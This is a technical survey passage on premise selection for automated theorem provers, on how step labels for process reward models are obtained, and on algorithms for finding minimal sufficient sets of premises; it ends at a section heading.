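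This method compares the goal directly with each fact, as MePo does, but training changes what counts as close. The training data are pairs of a goal and a premise from its known proof. Contrastive training moves the two embeddings in each pair closer together and moves the goal's embedding away from those of other facts. The standard loss, called InfoNCE, for one pair is

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + Σ exp(sⱼ/T)) ]

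where s⁺ is the goal's similarity to the premise its proof used, each sⱼ is its similarity to a negative example (a fact its proof didn't use), and T is a constant called the temperature. Suppose s⁺ is 0.80, there is one negative example with a similarity of 0.70, and T is 0.05, the value Zhu and colleagues chose. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the negative example's similarity rises to 0.85, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. With such a low temperature, small differences in similarity matter a great deal.

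Without negative examples, the network could minimize the loss by giving every statement the same embedding. Zhu and colleagues trained on batches of 256 pairs, with three randomly chosen negatives for each pair, so a batch contained 1,024 premises. For each goal, the other goals' premises also served as negatives, except those that its own proof had used. Removing the random negatives lowered the share of needed premises among the top 32 from 71.9% to 59.5%. Removing only the exception for shared premises lowered it to 69.6%. Treating an unused fact as a negative is questionable, because another proof might have used it (see the next section).

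### DeepMath and Magnushammer

*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) was the first work to apply deep learning to theorem proving on a large scale. Its networks learned from proofs that automated provers had found for theorems in the Mizar library. The best model combined two networks, one that read statements character by character and one that read them word by word, representing each defined symbol by an embedding of its definition. Of the test theorems that provers were already known to be able to prove, the prover E proved 67.9% when this model chose the premises and 65.1% when nearest neighbours did. The word-level network alone reached 66.4%. Together with nearest neighbours it covered 74.25%, so each method led to proofs that the other missed.

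Alemi and colleagues kept looking for unused facts that the network had ranked above a needed one, and added these "hard negatives" to the training data. This doubled the number of theorems that E could prove from the 16 top-ranked premises.

*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Antoniak and colleagues, 2023) added a second stage called reranking. An encoder first retrieves 1,024 premises. A second model then processes the goal together with each premise and estimates the probability that the premise is relevant. Processing both texts together is more accurate than comparing separately computed embeddings, but it is far slower, so it is practical only for a short list. For each correct pair, the second model was trained on 15 incorrect pairs that the first stage had ranked highly.

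Magnushammer proved 59.5% of 1,000 problems from an archive of Isabelle proofs, while Sledgehammer proved 38.3%. The two systems differ in more than premise selection, because Magnushammer passes its premises directly to many of Isabelle's own proof methods instead of to external provers. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share, is a fairer baseline for measuring what learning adds. Isabelle proved 30.6% of the problems when it received BM25's premises in the same way as Magnushammer's. Reranking contributed only a little of the gain, since a smaller version of Magnushammer proved 54.2% without it and 56.3% with it.

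### LeanHammer's training data

Earlier selectors for Lean, such as ReProver, learned to predict which premises the next proof step mentions. A hammer has to finish the whole proof, so Zhu and colleagues pair each goal with all the premises in the proof of its theorem, including those that Lean's automation used without naming them. They also print every statement with full names and no special notation, so that its embedding doesn't depend on how someone wrote it.

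The table shows the results on theorems held back from training. A theorem counts as proved if any of four versions of the hammer proved it.

| Source of premises | Needed premises in the top 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver, retrained on the same theorems | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| MePo, adapted to Lean | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| LeanHammer's selector | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| LeanHammer's selector or MePo | | 37.6% |
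| The human-written proof | | 43.0% |

Adding MePo, a formula from 2007 that needs no training, raised the total by 4.3 points, just as it had helped MaSh. A poor selection of premises can be worse than none. With ReProver's premises, the hammer's default version proved 12.0% of the theorems, fewer than it proved with no library premises.

The selector also worked outside the library it learned from. On problems from six other Lean projects, the default version proved 20.7% on average, compared with 14.9% with no premises and 26.1% with the premises used in the human-written proofs. Zhu and colleagues left out reranking because early experiments showed no benefit. Their hammer takes at least 16 premises and tolerates irrelevant ones, so the exact order of the list matters little.

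### Retrieval for a whole proof

Whether a premise is useful sometimes depends on the choice of proof strategy. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) cannot be factored into polynomials with integer coefficients when p is prime. Textbooks use a substitution and a test called Eisenstein's criterion. A shorter proof in Lean shows that the expression is a "cyclotomic polynomial" and cites the library's theorem that these cannot be factored, but that term does not appear in the problem.

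LeanSearch v2 has a language model write a sketch of a proof, with a search query for each step. The system searches Lean's library for each query, and a second model discards results that wouldn't help. A judge then checks whether the library supports the sketch. If it doesn't, the first model revises the sketch and the search starts again, up to three times. Gao and colleagues did not train the search models on Lean's proofs. The system uses general-purpose models whose earlier training covered a lot of mathematics, so it learns from past proofs only indirectly.

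LeanSearch v2 was tested on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. The premises of each theorem's proof were put into groups of interchangeable lemmas. LeanSearch v2's first ten results included a member of 46.1% of the groups, compared with 38.0% for the best general retrieval system tested and 9.3% for the best selector that works from the current state of a Lean proof. The 9.3% figure understates how well such selectors perform the task they are designed for, which is finding premises for the next step.

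Gao and colleagues then gave the retrieved premises to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on 100 graduate-level algebra problems, allowing up to eight rounds of correction after the first attempt at each. It proved 20% with LeanSearch v2, 16% with the next-best retriever and 4% with no retrieval.

*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes more direct use of past proofs. The system finds library entries that match a query and divides a score among them. It then repeatedly passes part of each entry's score to the facts that its statement or proof uses, and returns the rest to the starting entries. This is personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If two matching theorems have equal scores and each uses two facts, one of which they share, the shared fact receives twice as much as either of the others. MaSh's nearest-neighbour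 method scores facts in a similar way, but PageRank also follows longer chains of links.

When searching for one particular library entry, Lean Graph Search returned it in the first 100 results for 94.7% of queries, compared with 82.7% for LeanSearch v2. The difference was smaller for whole proofs. Lean Graph Search's first 20 results covered every premise group of some complete proof for 42.8% of the theorems, compared with 39.1% for LeanSearch v2.

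### Whether strong provers still need selection

Gao and colleagues acknowledge an objection to all this work, which is that a capable AI system can make up for a weak retriever by rephrasing its searches many times, or can prove the lemmas it needs itself instead of finding them in the library.

The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 32 turns per problem and showed it Lean's error messages after each failure. The table shows how many problems it solved. The ranges cover LeanSearch v2 and Lean Graph Search, each used in two ways.

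| Problems | No retrieval, 8 turns | No retrieval, 32 turns | Retrieval, 8 turns | Retrieval, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in graduate algebra | 35 | 47 | 49–56 | 70–75 |
| 50 from Mathlib | 15 | 23 | 31–33 | 39–41 |
| 30 basic olympiad problems | 12 | 16 | 14–16 | 18–21 |
| 30 advanced olympiad problems | 7 | 8 | 4–7 | 9–10 |

On algebra and Mathlib problems, the model solved more in 8 turns with retrieval than in 32 turns without it. At least for this model, then, having more turns to prove lemmas from scratch did not make up for being unable to search for them. Retrieval even lowered the total cost of the Mathlib problems in most settings, because the model needed fewer turns. It helped much less with olympiad problems, probably because they need a clever idea more often than an obscure theorem, and it raised their cost by 40% to 156%.

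The objection is stronger when it concerns how good the retriever has to be. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight rounds, LeanSearch v2 solved 14 of the algebra problems when it searched only after a failed attempt, and 20 when it also planned the whole proof first. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32 turns, it solved 70 and 73. The stronger model with more turns gained less from better retrieval, although it still depended heavily on having some. Later models may have memorized more of the library and depend less on retrieval.

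Selection still matters a lot for automated provers, which have no memory of the library. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, report that their systems proved 58.4% of Mizar's theorems when they had to choose the premises themselves, and over 75% when they could also use the premises of the human-written proofs. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) gave their new hammer the premises of the original proofs and ten seconds per theorem. It proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, including 21,158 that none of the other tools they tested could prove in that time. They leave selection from the full library to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of these theorems the hammer could prove if it had to select the premises itself.

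### Choosing context for a model or a checker

Choosing which documents to give a language model, or which earlier lines to give a second model that checks a step, is also premise selection. Suppose line 40 of a trace is "So the tickets cost 84 euros in total." Checking it requires line 3, "Each ticket costs 12 euros", and line 17, "Seven of us are going." Ranking the lines by shared vocabulary would probably put line 17 below "The hotel costs 310 euros in total", which is irrelevant. A selector trained on earlier checks could have learned that total costs depend on the number of people.

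Like MaSh, such a selector would need more than a history of use, because new lines have none. It should also use how recent a line is and which words it shares with the step.

It would be harder to record which items a language model used than which premises a proof used. The simplest record is everything in the context when the model answered correctly, but like the Presburger proofs, this would list many items when only a few mattered. Asking the model which lines it used gives a shorter list, but the list may be wrong. MaSh can safely learn from each new proof Sledgehammer finds because Isabelle has checked it. A selector trained on a model's apparent successes would also learn from wrong answers that nobody caught.

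The preference for selecting too many premises rather than too few also applies only partly to language models. Leaving out a needed line can make a valid step look unsupported, but including an irrelevant one can lead a model to a wrong verdict, so choosing how many lines to include requires measuring both kinds of error.

The filter in LeanSearch v2 can return nothing for a step, so the judge knows when nothing in the library supports it. This would be especially useful for reasoning traces, because a selector that always returns the ten closest lines would hide when a step is unsupported by anything the model wrote or was given.

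## Several proofs of one theorem, and what counts as a correct label

A selector that learns from past proofs usually treats the premises of one recorded proof as right and all other facts as wrong. If the library's proof of g, the goal from the first section, uses a, "a implies b" and "b implies g", the selector treats c and "c implies g" as wrong, although they are enough to prove g. Developers who train models on scores for individual reasoning steps face the same problem, because a correct step may not appear in the solution they compare it with.

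### Choosing which proof to learn from

Kühlwein and Urban, in *Learning from Multiple Proofs* (2012), tested how much the choice of proof matters, using the same 2,078 Mizar theorems as Alama and colleagues. Vampire had proved 1,328 of these theorems in earlier experiments, often in several ways. They counted proofs as different only if their sets of premises differed, which gave an average of 6.71 proofs per solved theorem, and 49 for one theorem.

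They trained one learning algorithm on several versions of the record. Every version used the human proof where no machine proof existed. For each theorem, the algorithm learned from proofs earlier in the library and ranked the available premises. They then ran Vampire for five seconds with the top 10 premises, five with the top 20, and so on up to 200.

| Premises recorded for each theorem | Result |
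|---|---|
| Those of the human proof | The baseline |
| Those of a random machine proof | Roughly as good as the baseline |
| Those of the machine proof with the fewest premises | More theorems proved than with random machine proofs, at every cutoff |
| Those of all known proofs together (the union) | Worse than learning from a single proof |
| Those of all known proofs, weighted by the share of proofs that use them (the average) | Better than the union, but little or no better than the baseline |

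The union did worse even though it contains the most information. Kühlwein and Urban suggest that it adds too many redundant premises, and that a prover benefits more from simple advice pointing in one direction than from a mixture of ideas. For g, the union marks five premises as equally relevant, although the shorter proof needs two. Machine proofs also contain some redundancy, because provers simplify statements with every equation they can apply, and some of these simplifications are unnecessary.

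Averaging was meant to fix this by giving high weights to premises that appear in almost every proof. But when the proofs differ a lot, every premise gets a low weight. The two proofs of g share no premises, so all five premises get a weight of ½. Kühlwein and Urban also tried rescaling the weights so that the largest is always 1. For g, this gives every premise a weight of 1, the same as taking the union of the two proofs.

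The best result came from mixing two rankings equally, one learned from the proofs with the fewest premises and one produced by SInE, the vocabulary filter. With the top 70 premises of this mixture, Vampire proved 823 theorems, 3.3% more than the previous best, which mixed SInE with a ranking learned from human proofs.

### When a premise is redundant

Kühlwein and Urban could not define redundancy exactly, and they use an example to explain why. Suppose a theorem has one proof from the premises {p1, p2} and another from {p1, p2, p3}. Then p3 looks redundant, since the first proof doesn't use it. If someone then finds a third proof from {p1, p3}, p2 looks redundant by the same reasoning. But removing both leaves only p1, and no known proof uses p1 alone.

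The puzzle comes from treating redundancy as a property of a single premise. Either p2 or p3 can be removed from the full set, but each becomes necessary once the other is removed, unless there is another, undiscovered proof. A training label that gives each premise its own number cannot express "p2 or p3". The union gives all three premises a weight of 1. The average over the three proofs gives p1 a weight of 1 and the other two ⅔ each, which correctly ranks p1 first but doesn't show that p2 and p3 are alternatives. One way to record that they are is to group interchangeable lemmas, as was done to test LeanSearch v2.

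### Why matching the record can mislead

Researchers often test a selector by its recall, the share of recorded premises that it ranks highly, because this takes much less computation than running a prover. Kühlwein and Urban used a strict version that counts the theorems for which all recorded premises appear among the top n. This measure did not predict how many theorems Vampire would prove when it was computed from human proofs. In their earlier experiments, SInE had scored worse than a learned selector on measures of this kind but had led to more proofs, because Vampire used SInE's premises to find proofs very different from the human ones. Recall computed from the machine proofs with the fewest premises matched Vampire's results better, but still imperfectly.

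Kaliszyk and Urban saw similar differences in Flyspeck, where some machine proofs used different ideas from the original and some were simpler. If the record contains only the longer proof of g, a selector that returns c and "c implies g" has a recall of zero, even though the prover would prove g from them at once.

Collecting more proofs helps only partly. In *Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Piotrowski and Urban gathered 24,087 proofs of 1,469 Mizar theorems, with up to 265 for one theorem. They compared two methods of choosing premises. One ranks each premise separately, and the other is a neural network that chooses premises one after another, taking its earlier choices into account. In the basic version of the test, the rankings covered 56% of the premises in the known proofs and the network's choices covered 46%. Yet the prover E proved 29% of the test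 theorems with the network's choices and 25% with the rankings.

Premises that are individually good may not work together. For g, the selections {a, c} and {c, c implies g} each contain two of the five premises in the known proofs, but only the second proves g. Piotrowski and Urban measured overlap with known proofs and also ran the prover E, partly because E often found new proofs, which the overlap measures don't count.

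The labels also depend on which prover found the proofs. Kühlwein and Urban used Vampire's shortest premise lists to rank premises for two other provers, E and Z3. E gained less than Vampire had, which suggests that provers benefit most from rankings based on their own proofs. But Z3 gained about as much as Vampire, and slightly more at some cutoffs, so rankings based on one prover's proofs can also help another.

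### Labels for reasoning steps

Process supervision means training a model on scores for each step of its reasoning instead of only for its final answer. The scores often come from a process reward model, a second model trained on labelled steps. Developers also use process reward models to choose the best of several answers.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "process reward model" for models that estimate either whether a step is correct or the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer, often called the step's value. A step can be correct and still have a low value, such as expanding a bracket correctly in a way that leads nowhere. If the model is sure to correct a slip later, the incorrect step can have a high value.

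Correctness becomes hard to define after the first mistake. Suppose one line is "7 × 8 = 54" and the next is "adding 10 gives 64". The second line gives the wrong value for 7 × 8 + 10, but it follows from the first. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling whether everything up to a given step is free of errors. Under this definition, a solution stays erroneous after its first error, even if the model later retracts the mistake. A section below covers another approach, which checks each step against the lines it relies on.

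### Labels from a reference solution

The easiest way to label a step is to compare it with a known solution. *StructReward* (2026) describes a training reward that matches the result of each step, in order, with the results in a reference, and gives no reward for unmatched steps. This prevents a model from increasing its reward by adding irrelevant steps, but it measures agreement with the reference, not correctness. *ExpRL* (2026) similarly instructs a judge model to count a step that takes a different approach only if it explicitly supports the same intermediate claims as the reference.

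Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, measured how often such comparisons go wrong. They wrote 150 templates that each generate an engineering problem and a worked solution. Software searches a model's answer for the solution's intermediate values, called milestones, and a judge model rules on any that the software can't find. One correct answer scored ⅓ because its valid route skipped two of the three milestones. Engineers reviewed a sample of the milestones ruled missing, and in a third of their reviews they judged that the model's route didn't need the milestone.

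One drawback of letting the judge excuse milestones as "not needed" is that, in a test, it excused a quarter of the milestones that the answers did not state. Gull and colleagues therefore give no credit for that ruling. Excusing milestones also affects comparisons between models. Under plain matching, Claude Sonnet 5 covered significantly more milestones than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers set aside the milestones that the judge considered unnecessary.

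A more tolerant grading prompt, in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), tells the judge that the reference may not be the only valid solution, and not to deduct points automatically for a missing step that another method doesn't need. The labels then depend on whether the judge can recognize a valid alternative. Matching against a reference may also provide too little training signal. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many process rewards, including matching intermediate values, on three model sizes and two datasets, without finding one that helped.

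### Labels from people

Human labellers can accept a valid step that appears in no reference, but they are expensive and don't always agree. In the study by Gull and colleagues, three engineers labelled every step of 300 answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.966 on final answers but 0.781 on steps. When engineers labelled some of the same answers twice, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.828 on a similar scale.

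Human labels show that a solution with the right answer can still contain errors, especially on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests the ability to find the first error in a solution. Its annotators checked solutions to problems at four levels of difficulty. Among solutions with the right answer, they found errors in 3.5% at the easiest level, 18.8% and 32.2% at the next two, and 51.8% at the hardest. Those solutions came from 2024 models, and the rates for current models on the same problems may well be lower.

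The problem persists, at least for small models. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a judge model check 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. It judged 18.2% of the steps to be wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% of the steps to be correct in solutions with wrong answers. Training that rewards or penalizes a whole solution by its answer therefore gives many steps the wrong signal.

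Good human labels do not guarantee a good reward model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones, since even a failed solution usually begins with several correct steps. Reward models also flag correct steps as wrong. Gull and colleagues tested three reward models on their engineering answers. Of the steps that the best one flagged in right answers, three out of four were correct.

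### Labels from rollouts

The third source of labels requires only the right final answer. A program takes the solution up to some step, has a model complete it several times, and counts how many rollouts reach that answer. The usual "hard" label marks the step correct if at least one rollout does. Unlike labeling against a reference solution, this method does not restrict the model to one route.

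A rollout measures a step's value, so using it to label correctness causes errors in both directions. Suppose a correct step is so hard to build on that each rollout has only a 10% chance of success. If we run eight rollouts, all of them will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be marked wrong. If a step is wrong but each rollout has a 10% chance of repairing it, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will be marked correct.

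Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that some placed the first error too early and others too late. The early labels were concentrated on problems that the completing model rarely solved. Labels came too late when the model repaired the mistake and carried on. To partly correct for these errors, they divide the success rate near a suspected error by the model's success rate on the whole problem. If a model solves a problem half the time and succeeds in 40% of rollouts from some step, that step scores 0.8 instead of 0.4.

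Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the accuracy of hard labels against human labels. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67% across seven completing models. Labels from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, were less accurate than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. The researchers then used a judge model to find successful rollouts that explicitly corrected the step under test, and counted those rollouts as failures. This raised accuracy for every completing model, but only to between 67% and 71%.

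In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts per step and varied how many had to succeed for the step to be labeled correct. Their reward models got worse as the required number rose, probably because a stricter rule marks more correct but difficult steps as wrong. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that "correct" labels resting on few successful rollouts are the least reliable.

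Zhang and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different kinds of labels. The error-finding score in the table is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench. In the other test, each reward model chose one of eight answers to each problem.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Error-finding score | Right answers chosen |
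|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three. The differences in finding errors are much larger. Rollout labels did best on the easiest part of ProcessBench, scoring 74.0 to human labels' 68.2, but on the hardest part they scored 19.8 to human labels' 44.3. Choosing answers is also a poor test of a step checker, because a reward model loses credit when it rejects a flawed solution that has the right answer.

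Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions, about 40%, where rollouts and a judge model agreed on where the first error was. A model trained on these found errors much better than one trained on rollout labels alone, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

### What running the prover can and cannot replace

Kühlwein and Urban could give the selected premises to Vampire and see whether it found a proof, so they didn't need to know whether a premise label was correct. The nearest equivalent for a trace is a rollout, which tests usefulness in much the same way. Both tests can succeed by a route that isn't in any record. Both also depend on the program used, so a failure may mean only that the program was too weak or had too little time.

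A successful proof and a successful rollout establish different things. If Vampire proves g from c and "c implies g", those premises are sufficient regardless of the prover. If a model reaches the right answer after a doubtful step, the step may have been correct, or the model may have repaired it, ignored it or made a second error that cancelled the first. More rollouts give a better estimate of the step's value but don't show which of these happened.

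A closer equivalent exists where software can check the steps, as in the logic puzzles used to teach models A* search. In ordinary text, software can check only some of the steps. Gull and colleagues built software that recalculates the arithmetic written out in an answer, and experts confirmed 171 of the 189 errors they reviewed. But many mistakes are not arithmetical. When the researchers inserted 60 misstated rules or formulas into sound answers without changing any numbers, the automatic checks caught none of them, and each of four judge models identified at most about a third as errors.

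## Minimal sufficient sets of premises

A set of premises is sufficient for a goal if the goal follows from it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one premise makes it insufficient, and smallest if no sufficient set has fewer premises. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than a smallest one.

The goal g from the first section shows the difference. Of the 22 sufficient subsets of its six premises, only two are minimal: {c, c implies g} and {a, a implies b, b implies g}. The pair is the smallest sufficient set. The set of three is also minimal, because g doesn't follow from any two of its members.

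The record of a finished proof usually gives a sufficient set of premises, but the set often includes some that aren't needed. Removing these gives a premise selector better training data and shows readers what the proof relies on.

### Deleting premises one at a time

The simplest method goes through the premises once, removing each one and putting it back if the goal no longer follows from those that remain. The table shows this for g, starting from either end of the list.

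| Test | Listed order | Result | Reverse order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | removed | d | removed |
| 2 | a implies b | removed | c implies g | removed |
| 3 | b implies g | removed | c | removed |
| 4 | c | kept | b implies g | kept |
| 5 | c implies g | kept | a implies b | kept |
| 6 | d | removed | a | kept |

In the listed order, g still follows after the first three deletions because c and "c implies g" remain. Neither of those can then be deleted, so the result is the pair. In reverse order, the method deletes the pair first and has to keep the other three premises. Someone who prefers one of the two proofs can get it by testing the other proof's premises first.

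One pass is enough because logic is monotonic. Suppose the method keeps c because g doesn't follow from the other premises still in the set. Later deletions only remove more premises, so g still can't follow without c, and c doesn't need to be tested again.

Monotonicity also means that removing members one at a time is enough to test whether a set is minimal. If every set with one member missing is insufficient, so is every set with several missing. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) gives "has an odd number of members" as an example of a non-monotonic property. Starting from three members, deletion would keep all three because removing any one leaves two, but a single member would have been enough. A language model's answer isn't monotonic either, which complicates deleting sentences from a trace, the subject of the next section.

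### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets

Much of the research on minimal sets concerns contradictions. A set of statements is unsatisfiable if they cannot all be true, and a minimal unsatisfiable subset is one that becomes satisfiable when any member is removed. Minimizing a proof's premises is a closely related problem, because g follows from some premises exactly when those premises and "not g" cannot all be true. One can therefore add "not g" to the premises, hold it fixed, and delete premises as long as the contradiction remains.

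*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives an example with five statements: "not C", "A or not B", "C or not B", "not A", and "B". They contain two minimal unsatisfiable subsets, one with "B", "C or not B" and "not C", and the other with "B", "A or not B" and "not A". Only "B" belongs to both, so it is the only statement whose removal alone resolves the contradiction.

*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) states a general rule for such repairs as a proposition. A set of statements is a minimal repair exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal unsatisfiable subset and would no longer do so if any statement were dropped from it. Making the goal g unprovable therefore requires removing one premise from the set of three and one from the pair, which gives six minimal repairs, such as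 removing a and c.

Marques-Silva and Janota show that many other problems about logical formulas can be reduced to finding a minimal set with a monotonic property. The same algorithms work for all of them, as long as a program can test whether a given set has the property.

### Reducing the number of tests

Deletion takes one test per premise, so a list of 1,000 facts needs 1,000 prover runs. But it was the most common method in 2015, according to *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* (2015), and *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) still uses it for the shrinking step.

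Minimization takes much less computation if the prover reports which facts it used. *HOL/Tools/Sledgehammer/sledgehammer_minimize.ML*, an older version of Sledgehammer's minimizer by Meyer and Blanchette, first runs the prover on the whole list and discards every fact that the proof didn't use. It then deletes facts one at a time, and whenever the prover finds another proof, it again discards the facts that proof didn't use. If the first proof of g used a, "a implies b" and "b implies g", the minimizer would drop the other three premises at once. It would then need only three more runs to find that the remaining premises are all needed.

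Some provers can't report what they used and simply list every fact. If the reported list has 20 or more facts, the minimizer therefore switches to a binary method:

1. Split the facts into two halves.
2. If either half is sufficient, discard the other and start again with the half that is left.
3. If neither is sufficient, minimize the first half while keeping the whole second half available. Then minimize the second half while keeping only what is left of the first.

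This takes at most two prover calls per split. Suppose a proof must use two particular facts out of 1,000 and needs no others. Deletion without reports takes 1,000 calls. The binary method takes at most 38, with two for the first split and up to 18 more to find each fact. The saving disappears when most of the facts are needed, and when all of them are needed, the binary method makes nearly twice as many calls as deletion.

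QuickXplain is a similar method that also works with any solver. Junker (2004) designed it for people who have given a program conflicting requirements, such as customers configuring a product. They usually want an explanation that contains the most important requirements, so the method takes an order of preference into account.

Rodler traces a run on eight elements, numbered 1 to 8, with two minimal sufficient sets, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}.

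| Test | Set tested | Sufficient? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | something from 5–8 has to stay |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | no | 7 or 8 has to stay |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | yes | keep 7, drop 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | yes | drop 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 7 | no | something from 1–4 has to stay |
| 6 | 1, 2, 7 | no | 3 or 4 has to stay |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | no | keep 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | no | keep 3 |
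| 9 | 3, 4, 7 | yes | drop 1 and 2 |

Deletion in numerical order would take eight tests here and end with {4, 5, 8}. On so short a list, QuickXplain saves nothing.

QuickXplain's result is also minimal, but this is less obvious, and Rodler wrote the proof because nobody had published one in the sixteen years since Junker's paper. The main step concerns a list split into two halves. Let X₂ be what the method keeps from the second half while the whole first half is available, and X₁ what it then keeps from the first half while X₂ is available. Suppose a proper subset of X₁ ∪ X₂ were sufficient. If it lacked a member of X₁, it would still be sufficient after adding all of X₂, by monotonicity, so X₁ wasn't minimal after all. If it lacked a member of X₂, adding the whole first half would show in the same way that X₂ wasn't minimal.

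### Why a smallest set is much harder to find

Checking that a set of five premises is minimal takes five tests, one for each member. To show that it is also a smallest set, we must rule out every set of four premises from the original list, and a list of 1,000 has about 41 billion of these. Good algorithms avoid testing them one by one, but the problem is still hard in theory and in practice.

Finding an assignment that satisfies a formula of true-or-false variables is hard, but checking one is easy. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check belong to the class NP. Checking a proposed smallest unsatisfiable subset is hard, because it requires showing that no assignment satisfies the subset. *Hitting Meets Packing* (2024) describes the problem of finding a smallest unsatisfiable subset as complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which means that it is among the hardest problems in that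 class. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ contains problems harder than any in NP.

Finding a minimal set of a particular form can be hard even when testing each set is easy. If every clause of a formula has at most two parts (as in "x or not y"), a program can quickly decide whether the formula is satisfiable and, if it isn't, quickly find a minimal unsatisfiable subset. But *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a formula has a minimal unsatisfiable subset of certain especially simple kinds.

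A minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) uses minimal sets to explain the next deduction in puzzles such as sudoku. Deletion sometimes returned sets with over 300 members, which are useless as explanations, although a set of fewer than ten was usually enough for some deduction in the puzzle. Changing the order of deletion didn't help, because the solver's first few answers had already removed part of every small set.

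The remedy was to delete a random share of the elements first and see whether a contradiction remained. Deleting a quarter of the elements leaves a set of five intact about 24% of the time and a set of fifteen only about 1% of the time, so any set that survives is likely to be small. The program chooses the share so that a set of the largest acceptable size has at least a one-in-ten chance of surviving, and tries 20 times. The chance that at least one attempt preserves such a set is about 88%. This makes small sets easier to find but doesn't prove that the result is a smallest one.

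### What Mizar proofs need

Mizar proofs rely on many facts that their text doesn't mention. Suppose a theorem applies a function defined on the integers to a natural number. The theorem makes sense only because every natural number is an integer, and Mizar fills in this fact by itself. An automated prover can't do that, and without the fact it may report that the goal doesn't follow.

Alama, Mamane and Urban (2011), in *Dependencies in Formal Mathematics*, set out to list all the dependencies of each theorem and definition in the first 100 articles of the Mizar library. An article is a file of related results with an environment, the background material that Mizar loads to check it. Environments contain far more than the articles need. If an article needs one definition from another article, it gets all of the other article's definitions.

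They began by rewriting the articles so that unrelated things no longer shared a statement. In one of their examples, a single line declares four variables, one of which stands for a cardinal number. A theorem that used any of the other three would seem to depend on the theory of cardinal numbers. Declaring each variable on its own line avoids this. Next they split every article into "micro-articles" containing one item each, such as a theorem or a definition. Finally, they shrank the environment of each micro-article by a binary search, rerunning Mizar until they could remove nothing more. Alama (2011), in *mizar-items*, calls this approach brute force because it hides one piece of implicit information after another and checks whether Mizar still accepts the item.

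Processing the 100 articles took about a day. For Coq, another proof assistant, the same researchers recorded what the program used as it ran, which took about 40 minutes for a library of similar size. That record isn't minimal, because if Coq's automation draws in every fact it can find, the surplus facts stay on the list.

In their study of premise selection, Alama and colleagues give averages for 33 Mizar articles. The table shows five of these articles, in library order. The last column is an older estimate, made by starting with the cited facts and repeatedly adding background facts about the symbols involved until none were left to add.

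| Article | Different facts cited per theorem | Facts needed after minimization | Older, safe overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| enumset1 | 2.7 | 10.67 | 10.82 |
| funct_1 | 3.4 | 22.94 | 42.05 |
| funct_2 | 2.5 | 30.77 | 92.45 |
| tmap_1 | 4.5 | 47.04 | 140.0 |
| tex_2 | 5.0 | 37.31 | 155.6 |

A theorem in funct_2, an article about functions, cites two or three facts but needs about 31. The overestimate is almost exact for enumset1, near the start of the library, but more than four times as long as necessary for tex_2. Later articles have more background material to draw in.

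Exact lists also save work when someone edits an item in the library. If Mizar rechecked every file that depends on the changed item's file, it would recheck 3,661 items on average. With the minimized lists, the average is 760, and the median falls from about 2,378 to 156.

### How much the minimized data helped

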